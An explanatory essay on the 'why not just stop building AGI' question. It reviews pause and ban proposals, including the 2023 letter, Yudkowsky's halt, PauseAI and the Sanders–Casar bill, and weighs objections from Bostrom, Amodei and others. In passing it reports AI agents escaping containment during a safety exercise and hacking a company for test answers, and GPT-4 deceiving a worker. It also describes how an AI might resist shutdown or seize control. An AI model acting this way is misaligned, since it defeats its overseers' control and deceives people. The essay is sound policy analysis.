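# "Why not just stop building AGI?": the proposal, the objections and whether it could work

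## What the question asks, and how AI safety FAQs answer it

Newcomers to AI safety ask "Why not just stop building AGI?" often enough that introductory sites have a prepared answer. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their executives have warned that it could end in catastrophe. The question covers both whether stopping would be good and whether anyone could make it happen, and people who agree on the first often disagree on the second.

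Writers set different thresholds for AGI. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio sets it at the level of a human expert on basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, thinks the step from AGI to superintelligence might take only months. A trained system that matched the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, all working nonstop to build better AI.

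Bengio's case for danger starts with alignment, the unsolved problem of making such a system behave as its developers intend. Engineers design how a model learns, but what it ends up learning is largely opaque to them. An AI with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off and to gain control over its surroundings, because both help it achieve the goal. A system cleverer than its overseers could also find loopholes in their instructions, as corporate lawyers do in statutes. Bengio does not claim that this will happen, and he mentions that his friend Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, sees some of these matters very differently. He argues that because human extinction is among the possible outcomes, the people who want to go ahead owe everyone else strong evidence of safety.

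### What "stop" can mean

The smallest version of the proposal is for one company to give up its own AGI work. Its board could decide this at any time, but its rivals would carry on. A pause for a fixed time is more demanding because it is meant to bind many developers at once. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months.

Other proposals make the halt conditional. The forum post *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* defends delaying AGI until alignment is good enough, which its author expects "anywhere between soon and never". A conditional halt can therefore become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. PauseAI, a volunteer campaign group, asks governments to pause the development of superhuman AI, and reports that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists.

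A ban on superintelligence has no preset end date, but it leaves a great deal of AI alone. The essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* recommends the slogan "We should just not build AGI" but also recommends building specialised, interpretable tools that do not act on their own. Its argument does not depend on alignment failing, because ordinary people might reasonably see the release of even a perfectly obedient AGI as a hostile act by its owner.

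None of these proposals would end all AI research, though critics suspect that stopping AGI would require it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the post about postponement that nobody knows which line of research will lead to AGI, so he could not see how to stop AGI research without stopping other AI research too. This is a good objection to any rule that forbids "AGI research" by name, but a much weaker one to a rule that limits something measurable, such as the computing power that goes into a single model.

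### The answer on AISafety.info

AISafety.info's *Why don't we just not build AGI if it's so dangerous?*, written by a team of specialists and volunteers, is three short paragraphs long. It begins by acknowledging that not building AGI is "a live idea on the table", and cites the 2023 letter and an article published in *Time* less than a week later. In that article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of the danger, told AI labs to shut everything down.

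The difficulty is that avoiding the danger "requires that no one ever builds unaligned AGI". This condition covers every possible builder for all future time, so a single holdout would break it. The team expects holdouts because of competition. A company that gave up AGI research might expect others, more willing to push forward, to overtake it. They add that people who make their living from AI research might understandably be reluctant to stop. The entry ends by pointing to AI governance, the field that works on coordination problems like this one, in which everyone would gain by acting, but only if the others act too.

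The answer contains no argument that stopping would be bad. After the opening, it covers only whether stopping could happen, and its reasons vary in strength. Researchers' need to earn a living explains why they will not stop voluntarily, but it is a weak objection to a law. Competition is a reason for a company not to stop alone, but it also supports a binding agreement, because a company that fears its rivals has less to fear once they must stop too. The strongest claim is "no one ever", which applies only to unaligned AGI. A halt that lasted until researchers had solved alignment would satisfy it, so a permanent halt is not the only option.

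Other introductions also identify coordination as the obstacle. AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems*, a textbook chapter, uses game theory to explain how developers and states can each act rationally in their own interest and together produce an outcome that none of them wants. Bengio writes that if humanity solved the coordination problem perfectly, solving alignment would not be "an absolute necessity", because everyone could decline to run any experiment with a real risk of creating an uncontrolled AGI.

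Bengio does not think the reverse holds. A company or government in full control of an AGI could use it to dominate everyone else, so the world would need institutions to prevent abuse even if alignment were easy. This affects how to read the AISafety.info answer, because on Bengio's account the world has to face some of the difficulty of getting rivals to cooperate whether or not it stops building AGI.

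### Relinquishment, and strategies that need everyone

The exchange is older than the current AI companies. Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired (2000) for what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He was worried about self-replication in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He settled on relinquishment after rejecting space colonisation, which he thought would leave most people behind, and defensive shields, which he thought would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against.

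Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. By his account, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so inventing them makes a country less safe. He acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because the new technologies were commercial and did not divide into civilian and military uses as neatly as nuclear technology had. Checking compliance would therefore require inspections on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He thought this would be difficult but was "not an unsolvable" problem, and he hoped that scientists would adopt something like a Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle when necessary. Within months, the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that these developments were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical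 guidelines and responsible oversight.

Yudkowsky gave the sceptical answer its sharpest form, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He sorted strategies against catastrophe by how many people have to cooperate:

- A *unanimous* strategy is one that a single defector or a small group can defeat catastrophically. He called these unworkable, and remarked that people propose them anyway.
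- A *majoritarian* strategy needs most of some large group, such as a legislature or the member states of the United Nations. It sometimes works, given decades and people willing to devote their lives to it.
- A *local* strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place. A hundred million dollars is hard to raise, he observed, but vastly easier than global political change.

Under this scheme, speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one is majoritarian, and halting one tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy". Yudkowsky therefore favoured a local plan in which somebody builds a safe AI first and that AI prevents the dangerous ones. A few pages earlier, he had called not building a hostile AI in the first place excellent advice, but he had no hope that development would stop.

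Halting is classed as impossible because of two factual assumptions, that one defector can do global damage and that nobody can prevent the defection. Yudkowsky regarded the first as a fact of nature that people cannot change, but the second depends on what a defector needs, how visible those needs are and who controls the supply. Even in 2008, he classed *slowing* AI as difficult rather than impossible.

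### The complaint that this gives up too soon

The post on postponement, which predates most of the public argument, set out five objections its author had met: campaigning for delay would alienate AI researchers, useful regulation would be very hard to get, computing power would accumulate during the delay and allow a sudden jump at the end, the same effort would do more good in alignment research, and a delay might bind only careful developers. The author replied that a separate group could do the campaigning, that most people cannot do alignment research anyway, and that a global treaty would bind careful and careless developers alike. The author also said that the worry about accumulated computing power needed more thought. Most commenters were unconvinced. One thought "rather difficult" understated the difficulty of regulation, and compared it to inventing time travel.

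*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) criticises that mood. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, noticed a double standard. People around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence. When that proved hard and someone suggested trying to prevent the dangerous kind, they replied that coordinating so many people would be delusional. She used "slowing down" to mean anything from a general fall in AI funding, to shifting effort towards safer projects, to halting whole categories of work until there was strong confidence in their safety.

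Grace thought people pictured coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every country signs and is tempted to break. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If advanced AI is likely to kill its makers along with everyone else, then spreading good information would achieve much of the coordination needed, and stigma or similar laws arising separately in different countries could add to it. But the comparison with sand holds only to the extent that people share that belief. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent and the prize at trillions of dollars still has a reason to build it. Grace conceded that few people are pessimistic enough for the simple version of her argument to work.

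She answered the worry about losing an arms race with a toy model in which two players each decide whether to build. If building never destroys the world, each player should build regardless of what the other does, and if it always does, neither should build. At a 50 percent chance of destruction, with her other made-up payoffs, each does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable once both expect it. She didn't derive a policy from the numbers and concluded only that the situation is not obviously an arms race.

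Others had told Grace that delay was futile. She quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that if the leading labs all held back, they would only postpone the deadline, because graphics chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps improving. Grace answered that a couple of years is worth having. One year is eight billion person-years in which somebody may make progress on safety, governments may change, and the public may change its mind as fast as it did about Covid in February 2020. This seems right, but it assumes that people use the time.

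She also argued that pressing for caution does not betray AI researchers, because many of them share the worry. In surveys she cites, the median researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. She didn't think everyone had to be convinced, and guessed that persuading the ten most relevant heads of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted to having little evidence for this. Finally, she argued that ignorant regulators were no obstacle, since clumsy rules slow things down every day. This reply is her weakest, because a clumsy rule can slow the careful developers most, and she tentatively expected poorly aimed efforts to work "on net" without showing that they would.

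She called the whole pattern a "can't do attitude" and observed that the same attitude in 2005 would have stopped technical AI safety before it began. She leaned towards thinking that some efforts to slow AI were a good idea, but was sure only that the subject deserved thought.

Three years later, Nate Sharpe made the case against building AGI again in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). He had just finished a twelve-week course on AI safety, and discovered during his final review that others had published much the same argument years before. The AGI he describes is more powerful than Bengio's. It matches the smartest humans across essentially all domains, pursues aims for over a month, runs at least five times faster than people, copies easily and costs less than human labour. He attributes the drive to build it to competition, money, military advantage and a belief that technical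 progress is inevitable and good. To counter that belief, he lists technologies that people have restrained, but cautions that the incentives for AGI may be far stronger than in any earlier case.

Despite his title, Sharpe does not support an immediate pause on all frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. His reasons come from the researcher Carl Shulman: a pause achieves more if it happens closer to AGI, a premature pause that accomplishes nothing will discredit the next call for one, and a pause that is far from universal barely delays anything. Sharpe would rather governments agree now on the warning signs that would trigger a global halt. Meanwhile, he thinks developers should build systems that have one or perhaps two of three properties (autonomy, generality and high intelligence), but not all three. He considered the chatbots of the time to be within this limit because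 they were not yet agents that plan. The limit is hard to maintain, since a general-purpose model begins to cross it when developers give it tools and leave it to work alone. Sharpe jokes that how to keep enough companies and countries from crossing it is "left as an exercise for the reader". AISafety.info gives this same problem as the reason stopping is not simple.

### From "hard" to "not worth attempting"

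If coordination is hard, it is less likely to succeed. But whether to attempt it also depends on what success would be worth, what people would give up by trying, and what partial success would do. People who work on alignment reason this way about their own problem, even though many of them think they will probably not solve it in time.

A critic who argues that stopping AGI development is not worth attempting because it is hard needs another premise. One could be that anything short of complete success is worthless. Yudkowsky's talk of unanimous strategies encourages that view, and Grace's case for buying time answers it. Another could be that the attempt would backfire, because it might slow only cautious developers or lead to a sudden jump in capability later. That may be true, but it is a claim about the effects of stopping, so it needs separate evidence, and AISafety.info's entry offers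 none.

Campaigners also argue that pessimism makes a pause less likely. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* calls the belief that a pause is impossible "self-fulfilling", because it is a major reason why no one tries. The argument has some merit, since each developer keeps going partly because it expects the others to. But optimism alone would not be enough, because a government that agreed to stop would still want to know that its rivals had stopped too.

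Bengio writes that a perfectly coordinated humanity could "just" apply the precautionary principle, and the quotation marks around "just" are his. AISafety.info also accepts stopping as an idea worth considering and denies only that it would be simple to carry out. Both dispute the "just" in the question, which suggests that someone is in a position to make the decision.

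## The calls to stop: the 2023 pause letter, Yudkowsky and PauseAI

In March 2023, only a few companies could train an AI model more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, so they were best placed to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

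### A pause of at least six months

The letter's case rested partly on leading labs' own acknowledgement that their technology could pose profound risks. Yet the labs were racing to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of the computing power used for their models. The signatories said that point had arrived. They also argued that decisions about automating all jobs, or building minds that might replace people, "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This democratic argument holds even for someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction.

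During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers to create new regulators, establish liability for harm and track large pools of compute.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that companies could keep selling the systems they had already released and that most AI research could continue. The institute cited recombinant DNA research as a precedent. Scientists in that field halted experiments and then, at the 1975 Asilomar conference, agreed on rules for resuming them. The institute believed that the AI labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, which a joint commitment would relieve.

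The six-month limit is the weakest part of the proposal. The institute answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. But it conceded that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the pause would have ended before the work that justified it was finished. The institute hoped the pause would help create the political will for that work. The letter also set a more demanding condition with no time limit. It said developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable.

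The letter has 31,810 signatures. The Decoder reported that the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, signed too. The institute admitted that people had maliciously added some false names early on, after the text leaked, and that not every real signatory agreed with the whole letter.

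The letter demanded a verifiable pause, but reporters noticed that it did not suggest how to verify one. The institute partly answered this in its FAQ, where it wrote that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Inspectors could measure that computation, but the proposal leaves open who would inspect and what would happen to a company that refused.

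No leading developer announced a pause in the six months after the letter, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but criticised the letter for lacking technical nuance. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next generation of models. Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, in July, less than four months after signing. In September, Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models if they outran its safety measures, leaving the company to decide when to stop. It is hard to judge whether the letter helped to create political will, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were drawing politicians' attention to AI anyway.

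### Yudkowsky's indefinite halt

Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter. In his *Time* article of 29 March 2023, he wrote that he respected those who had, but that the letter understated the seriousness of the situation and asked for too little. He had heard that people outside the industry, when they learned of the danger, often said that perhaps nobody should build AGI, and he thought they deserved to know what stopping would take.

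Yudkowsky's argument concerns AI that is smarter than people, rather than the "human-competitive" systems in the letter. He thought humanity could survive creating such an AI, but only with great precision and scientific insights that nobody yet had. Because what AI systems learn is opaque to their developers, no one knows how to make one care about human life. A superintelligence that did not care could kill people without hating them, because it had other uses for the resources that keep them alive.

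Yudkowsky argued that researchers could not learn to make superhuman AI safe by trial and error, the way scientists usually solve hard problems, because the first serious failure would kill everyone who might learn from it. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 capabilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could take at least half as long. A six-month pause would hardly matter on that timescale, so he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt.

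Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on the claim that there is only one try at building superintelligence safely. Researchers can experiment with weaker systems many times, and if what they learn carries over to stronger ones, the first superintelligence will not really be a first attempt. Yudkowsky expects the lessons to fail once an AI can defeat its overseers, because nobody can safely test that situation in advance. A reader who disagrees with him on this can still favour a pause, but has much less reason to want one lasting decades.

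The measures he proposed would apply to everyone, including governments and militaries:

- States would shut down all the large clusters of the specialised chips that developers use to train AI, and end all large training runs.
- They would set a ceiling on the compute that anyone could use to train a model, and lower it over the years as better algorithms got more out of the same hardware.
- They would track every such chip sold, and make immediate agreements to stop the prohibited work from moving to another country.

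He considered exempting systems that solve problems in biology and learn nothing from internet text, but said he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all. He added that if the United States acted first, China needed to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. The falling ceiling improves on the letter's plan, because developers could build more capable models every year without exceeding a fixed limit.

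The passage on enforcement caused the controversy. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a chip cluster, other states should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argued that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange. Within days, a reporter raised the article at a White House briefing.

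Some critics read Yudkowsky's article as an invitation to violence. He clarified that he meant the lawful force of states enforcing an international agreement, and that he did not support violence by private individuals, which he said would not stop AI. Other critics had already understood this and still objected. One, who put the chance of catastrophe below 20 percent, thought it insane to risk nuclear war to prevent one, and many who agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger feared that the article would discredit them.

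His defenders replied that any serious treaty on something so dangerous relies on force as a last resort, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. They also pointed to Israel's air strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, neither of which led to war. But in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so the strikes are some evidence of how a coalition of great powers could treat a small holdout, but very little evidence of what would happen if the holdout were China or the United States.

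Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that any superintelligence built with present methods would end up with goals its makers did not choose and would kill everyone in pursuing them. They wrote up their remedy as a treaty in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website. According to its preamble, the treaty's stability depends on the parties' ability to verify one another's compliance.

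### PauseAI

Two months after the letter, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its members later demonstrated at the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and at OpenAI's headquarters three months after that. The organisation now has volunteers, national chapters and local groups around the world.

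PauseAI's demands fall between the letter's and Yudkowsky's. The proposal PauseAI (2024) published in October of that year would halt the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A model would count as more powerful if it had over a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations, or if its developers expected it to outperform GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt.

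PauseAI wants individual countries, especially the United States, to pause at once, but does not expect any of them to hold back for long while others continue. Its main goal is therefore a treaty that all members of the United Nations sign. An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would have to approve the release of new models and any training run above a certain size. PauseAI suggests one billion parameters, for example, which is fewer than OpenAI's GPT-2 had in 2019. University groups and small companies would therefore need the agency's permission for quite ordinary work.

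Both conditions for resuming are hard to meet. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it would never allow anyone to train such systems. Making a superintelligence safe would not be enough, because the campaign considers even a safe one too powerful for a single company or country to control.

A long pause would also have to cover more and more activities. PauseAI expects that better hardware and algorithms will one day let someone train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, and even progress in chip design. Limits on compute work only while training is expensive. As training gets cheaper, a government would have to restrict ideas as well, which brings back Byrnes's worry about halting other AI research too.

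PauseAI was small for most of its history. Two people attended its first protest in Britain, outside DeepMind's London office in 2023. One of them, Joseph Miller, now directs the British branch. He told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that growth had been steady until September 2026, when tens of thousands of people signed up within days. News reports of AI agents hacking companies, and warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade, had just drawn wide attention to the subject. Miller called 10 percent "somewhat optimistic" if nobody paused. He argued that his request was easier to grant than those of climate campaigners, because the public would not have to give up energy or anything else it already used. That is true of consumers, but the companies and governments that expect to profit from the next generation of models would give up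 a great deal.

*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that about 1,000 people attended a rally on 21 November 2026, which PauseAI described as its largest. Turnout was up from two, but still small compared with the number of sign-ups. Other groups have taken up similar demands. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered a nationwide American protest in October for a freeze on rapid AI development. In December, the environmental movement Extinction Rebellion helped lead a march of hundreds of people through London, partly to protest against data centers' energy use.

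### From a pause to a ban on superintelligence

By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had changed its headline demand from a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 to one on "the most powerful general AI systems". A limit tied to one model becomes outdated once many others surpass that model, and enforcing the old wording would have meant undoing work that several companies had already finished. A ban on superintelligence seems to avoid this problem, because nobody has built it and users would lose no existing product.

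The Future of Life Institute took this approach in its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably". Because the statement requires public support, solving alignment would not by itself lift the ban. The institute counts 134,015 signatories, more than four times as many as for the 2023 letter, ranging from Bengio to Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement's brevity made this alliance easier, because it contains no compute threshold or method of enforcement and people could sign it while disagreeing about both.

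In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who heads the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to act at once "instead of waiting for another warning shot". *Time* published the article on 23 September 2026, the same day that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill to prohibit superintelligent AI.

Sanders and Casar could point to a warning from July 2026, when over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* reports that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI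 and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology became too dangerous, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to honour them. On this view, the law would only hold the companies to their own promises.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department is running and has established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government would have to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

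The bill's definition is broader than its title suggests. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This includes systems that only match human performance, which most writers would call AGI. A separate definition covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

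The bill's strictest provision concerns six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, which it calls precursor characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

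Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI already in use, citing the sponsors' own press release. The release said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. The deception trait may cover even older models. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 FAQ mentioned that testers had got GPT-4 to trick a worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Read literally, the bill could therefore prohibit GPT-4, which the pause letter used as its upper limit.

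Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the new department would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to repair existing models instead of destroying them. But a ban on possession leaves little time for repairs, and nobody knows how to remove the ability to deceive from a general-purpose model while keeping it useful. The drafters had a reason to include precursors, since a law that applied only to finished superintelligence might take effect too late. But the abilities that make an AI dangerous are often the ones that make it valuable, and companies have been selling some of them for years.

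The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher, endorsed it. Trump opposes international control of AI and describes its development as a race the United States is winning. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

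In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. Its drafters would have to define the term, which the current bill uses once without explaining, and decide how much help from AI a human researcher could lawfully accept. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that month that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research.

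## Would stopping do more harm than good?

Even if every country passed a law like the one Sanders and Casar proposed and every company obeyed it, some people who take the dangers of AI seriously would still think the law was a mistake. They disagree with the campaigners about how much the world would lose by waiting and whether waiting would make anyone safer.

### The lives that delay might cost

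The best-known case against a long delay is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, including from AI. He points out that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people every day, and he expects that superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths. Opponents of AGI sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for severe heart disease, because everyone alive today will die without it.

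His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

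(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

A pause would postpone the launch without cancelling it, an option that model leaves out. Bostrom adds this option in later versions, where the chance of disaster falls as safety research advances. In these versions, it is usually best to launch at once if the initial risk is low, and to wait if it is higher, though typically for less than ten years. So even a calculation that counts only the lifespans of people now alive can favour some delay. Bostrom cautions that his models do not imply any particular policy.

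At 170,000 deaths a day, about 31 million people die in six months. This is an upper limit on how many deaths could result from a six-month delay, because it assumes that superintelligence would prevent every one of them.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out future generations. Bostrom's earlier work showed that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and leaves them for a later paper, but Häggström thinks an author is responsible for which half of the analysis he publishes first. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept a large risk of dying in the next few years for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

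The comparison with surgery fails on consent, because a patient accepts the risk only for himself, while an AI developer would be accepting it for everybody. Bostrom also notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. A pause would therefore be worse for some dying people who would rather take the risk, and its supporters seldom mention them.

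### Careless and authoritarian rivals

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would shape the rules for AI and could automate repression on a large scale.

The same worry applies to companies. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagined a careful company that thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds powerful AI first, but only 60 percent if a rival does. If the company stopped alone, it would make a good outcome less likely. If its rivals stopped too, no company would be taking either risk.

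This objection is therefore strong against a partial stop but weak against a universal one, which is what Yudkowsky and PauseAI want. A universal stop would even preserve the American lead for a while. The objection becomes strong again if some parties cheat or governments exempt their armed forces. Bostrom lists both among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that military projects would probably be less open and might do worse work on alignment.

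Some people who favour stopping still want the United States to stop first. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. One of its researchers, Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an international slowdown is serious, and then to negotiate hard for one. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. Because the partial stop is temporary under this plan, the United States would lose at most part of its lead.

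### Whether researchers could use the time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that pausing in 2023 "made little sense". He asked of any pause what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn about aligning powerful AI seemed to him like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

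Bostrom builds a similar idea into his models. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to guess what it will be like, so he expects them to make only moderate progress. He predicts a "safety windfall" once they have the system. Progress would be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slower as researchers used up the easier ideas. In many of his scenarios, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before releasing it widely.

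Amodei acknowledges that the objection is much weaker against a pause that begins now. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong. Researchers could keep studying these models during a halt to training, and Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Bostrom's plan has a different weakness, which is that it assumes developers can keep an AGI contained while they study it and that their rivals will give them the time. Yudkowsky argues that a system able to defeat its overseers is already dangerous in the laboratory. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped during a safety exercise, which is a reason to take his argument seriously.

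People also disagree about how much time researchers need. Lifland does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. If he is right, a short pause would be useful but would leave the main problem unsolved.

### The jump at the end

A pause that stops only training would leave chip factories running, so developers could use the accumulated hardware for a much larger training run as soon as the pause ended. Bostrom warns that the burst of progress from this "hardware overhang" could be riskier than steady growth. The world would also have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

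If the compute available for the largest training run grows by a factor of *g* each year, a pause of *t* years allows a jump of *g* to the power *t*. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the capacity of newly sold AI chips was growing 2.5-fold a year. The largest training run may not grow at the same rate, but the figure serves as an illustration. The last column of the table shows the result if governments also held the growth in compute to 25 percent a year.

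| Length of pause | Jump if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Jump if it grows 25 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| One year | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Two years | 6.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Five years | 98 times | 3.1 times |

The overhang is a weak objection to the six-month pause that the 2023 letter requested, because the jump would be smaller than one year of ordinary growth, but it is a serious objection to a five-year pause that covers only training. Better algorithms would make the jump larger. If each year they doubled what developers could do with a chip, the jump after two years would be about 25 times instead of 6. But companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train new models with them.

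Even a large jump after a pause would not usually make AI more advanced than it would have been without the pause. Developers would have reached the same amount of compute by the same date, but in smaller steps. The harm comes from skipping those steps, and a government could prevent that by gradually raising the permitted size of a training run.

Yudkowsky and others who favour a long halt would also limit the supply of chips. As the table shows, a two-year pause with strict limits on growth would allow no larger a jump than a six-month pause without them. But companies also need these chips to run AI products for their customers, so limiting the supply would make everybody lose more from the pause, which strengthens the objection about lost benefits.

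### Surveillance and concentrated power

Someone has to enforce limits on hardware, and Bostrom fears that a strong control apparatus could push the world toward totalitarianism. He also worries that a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban without anyone choosing it, so the world would never get the benefits of superintelligence.

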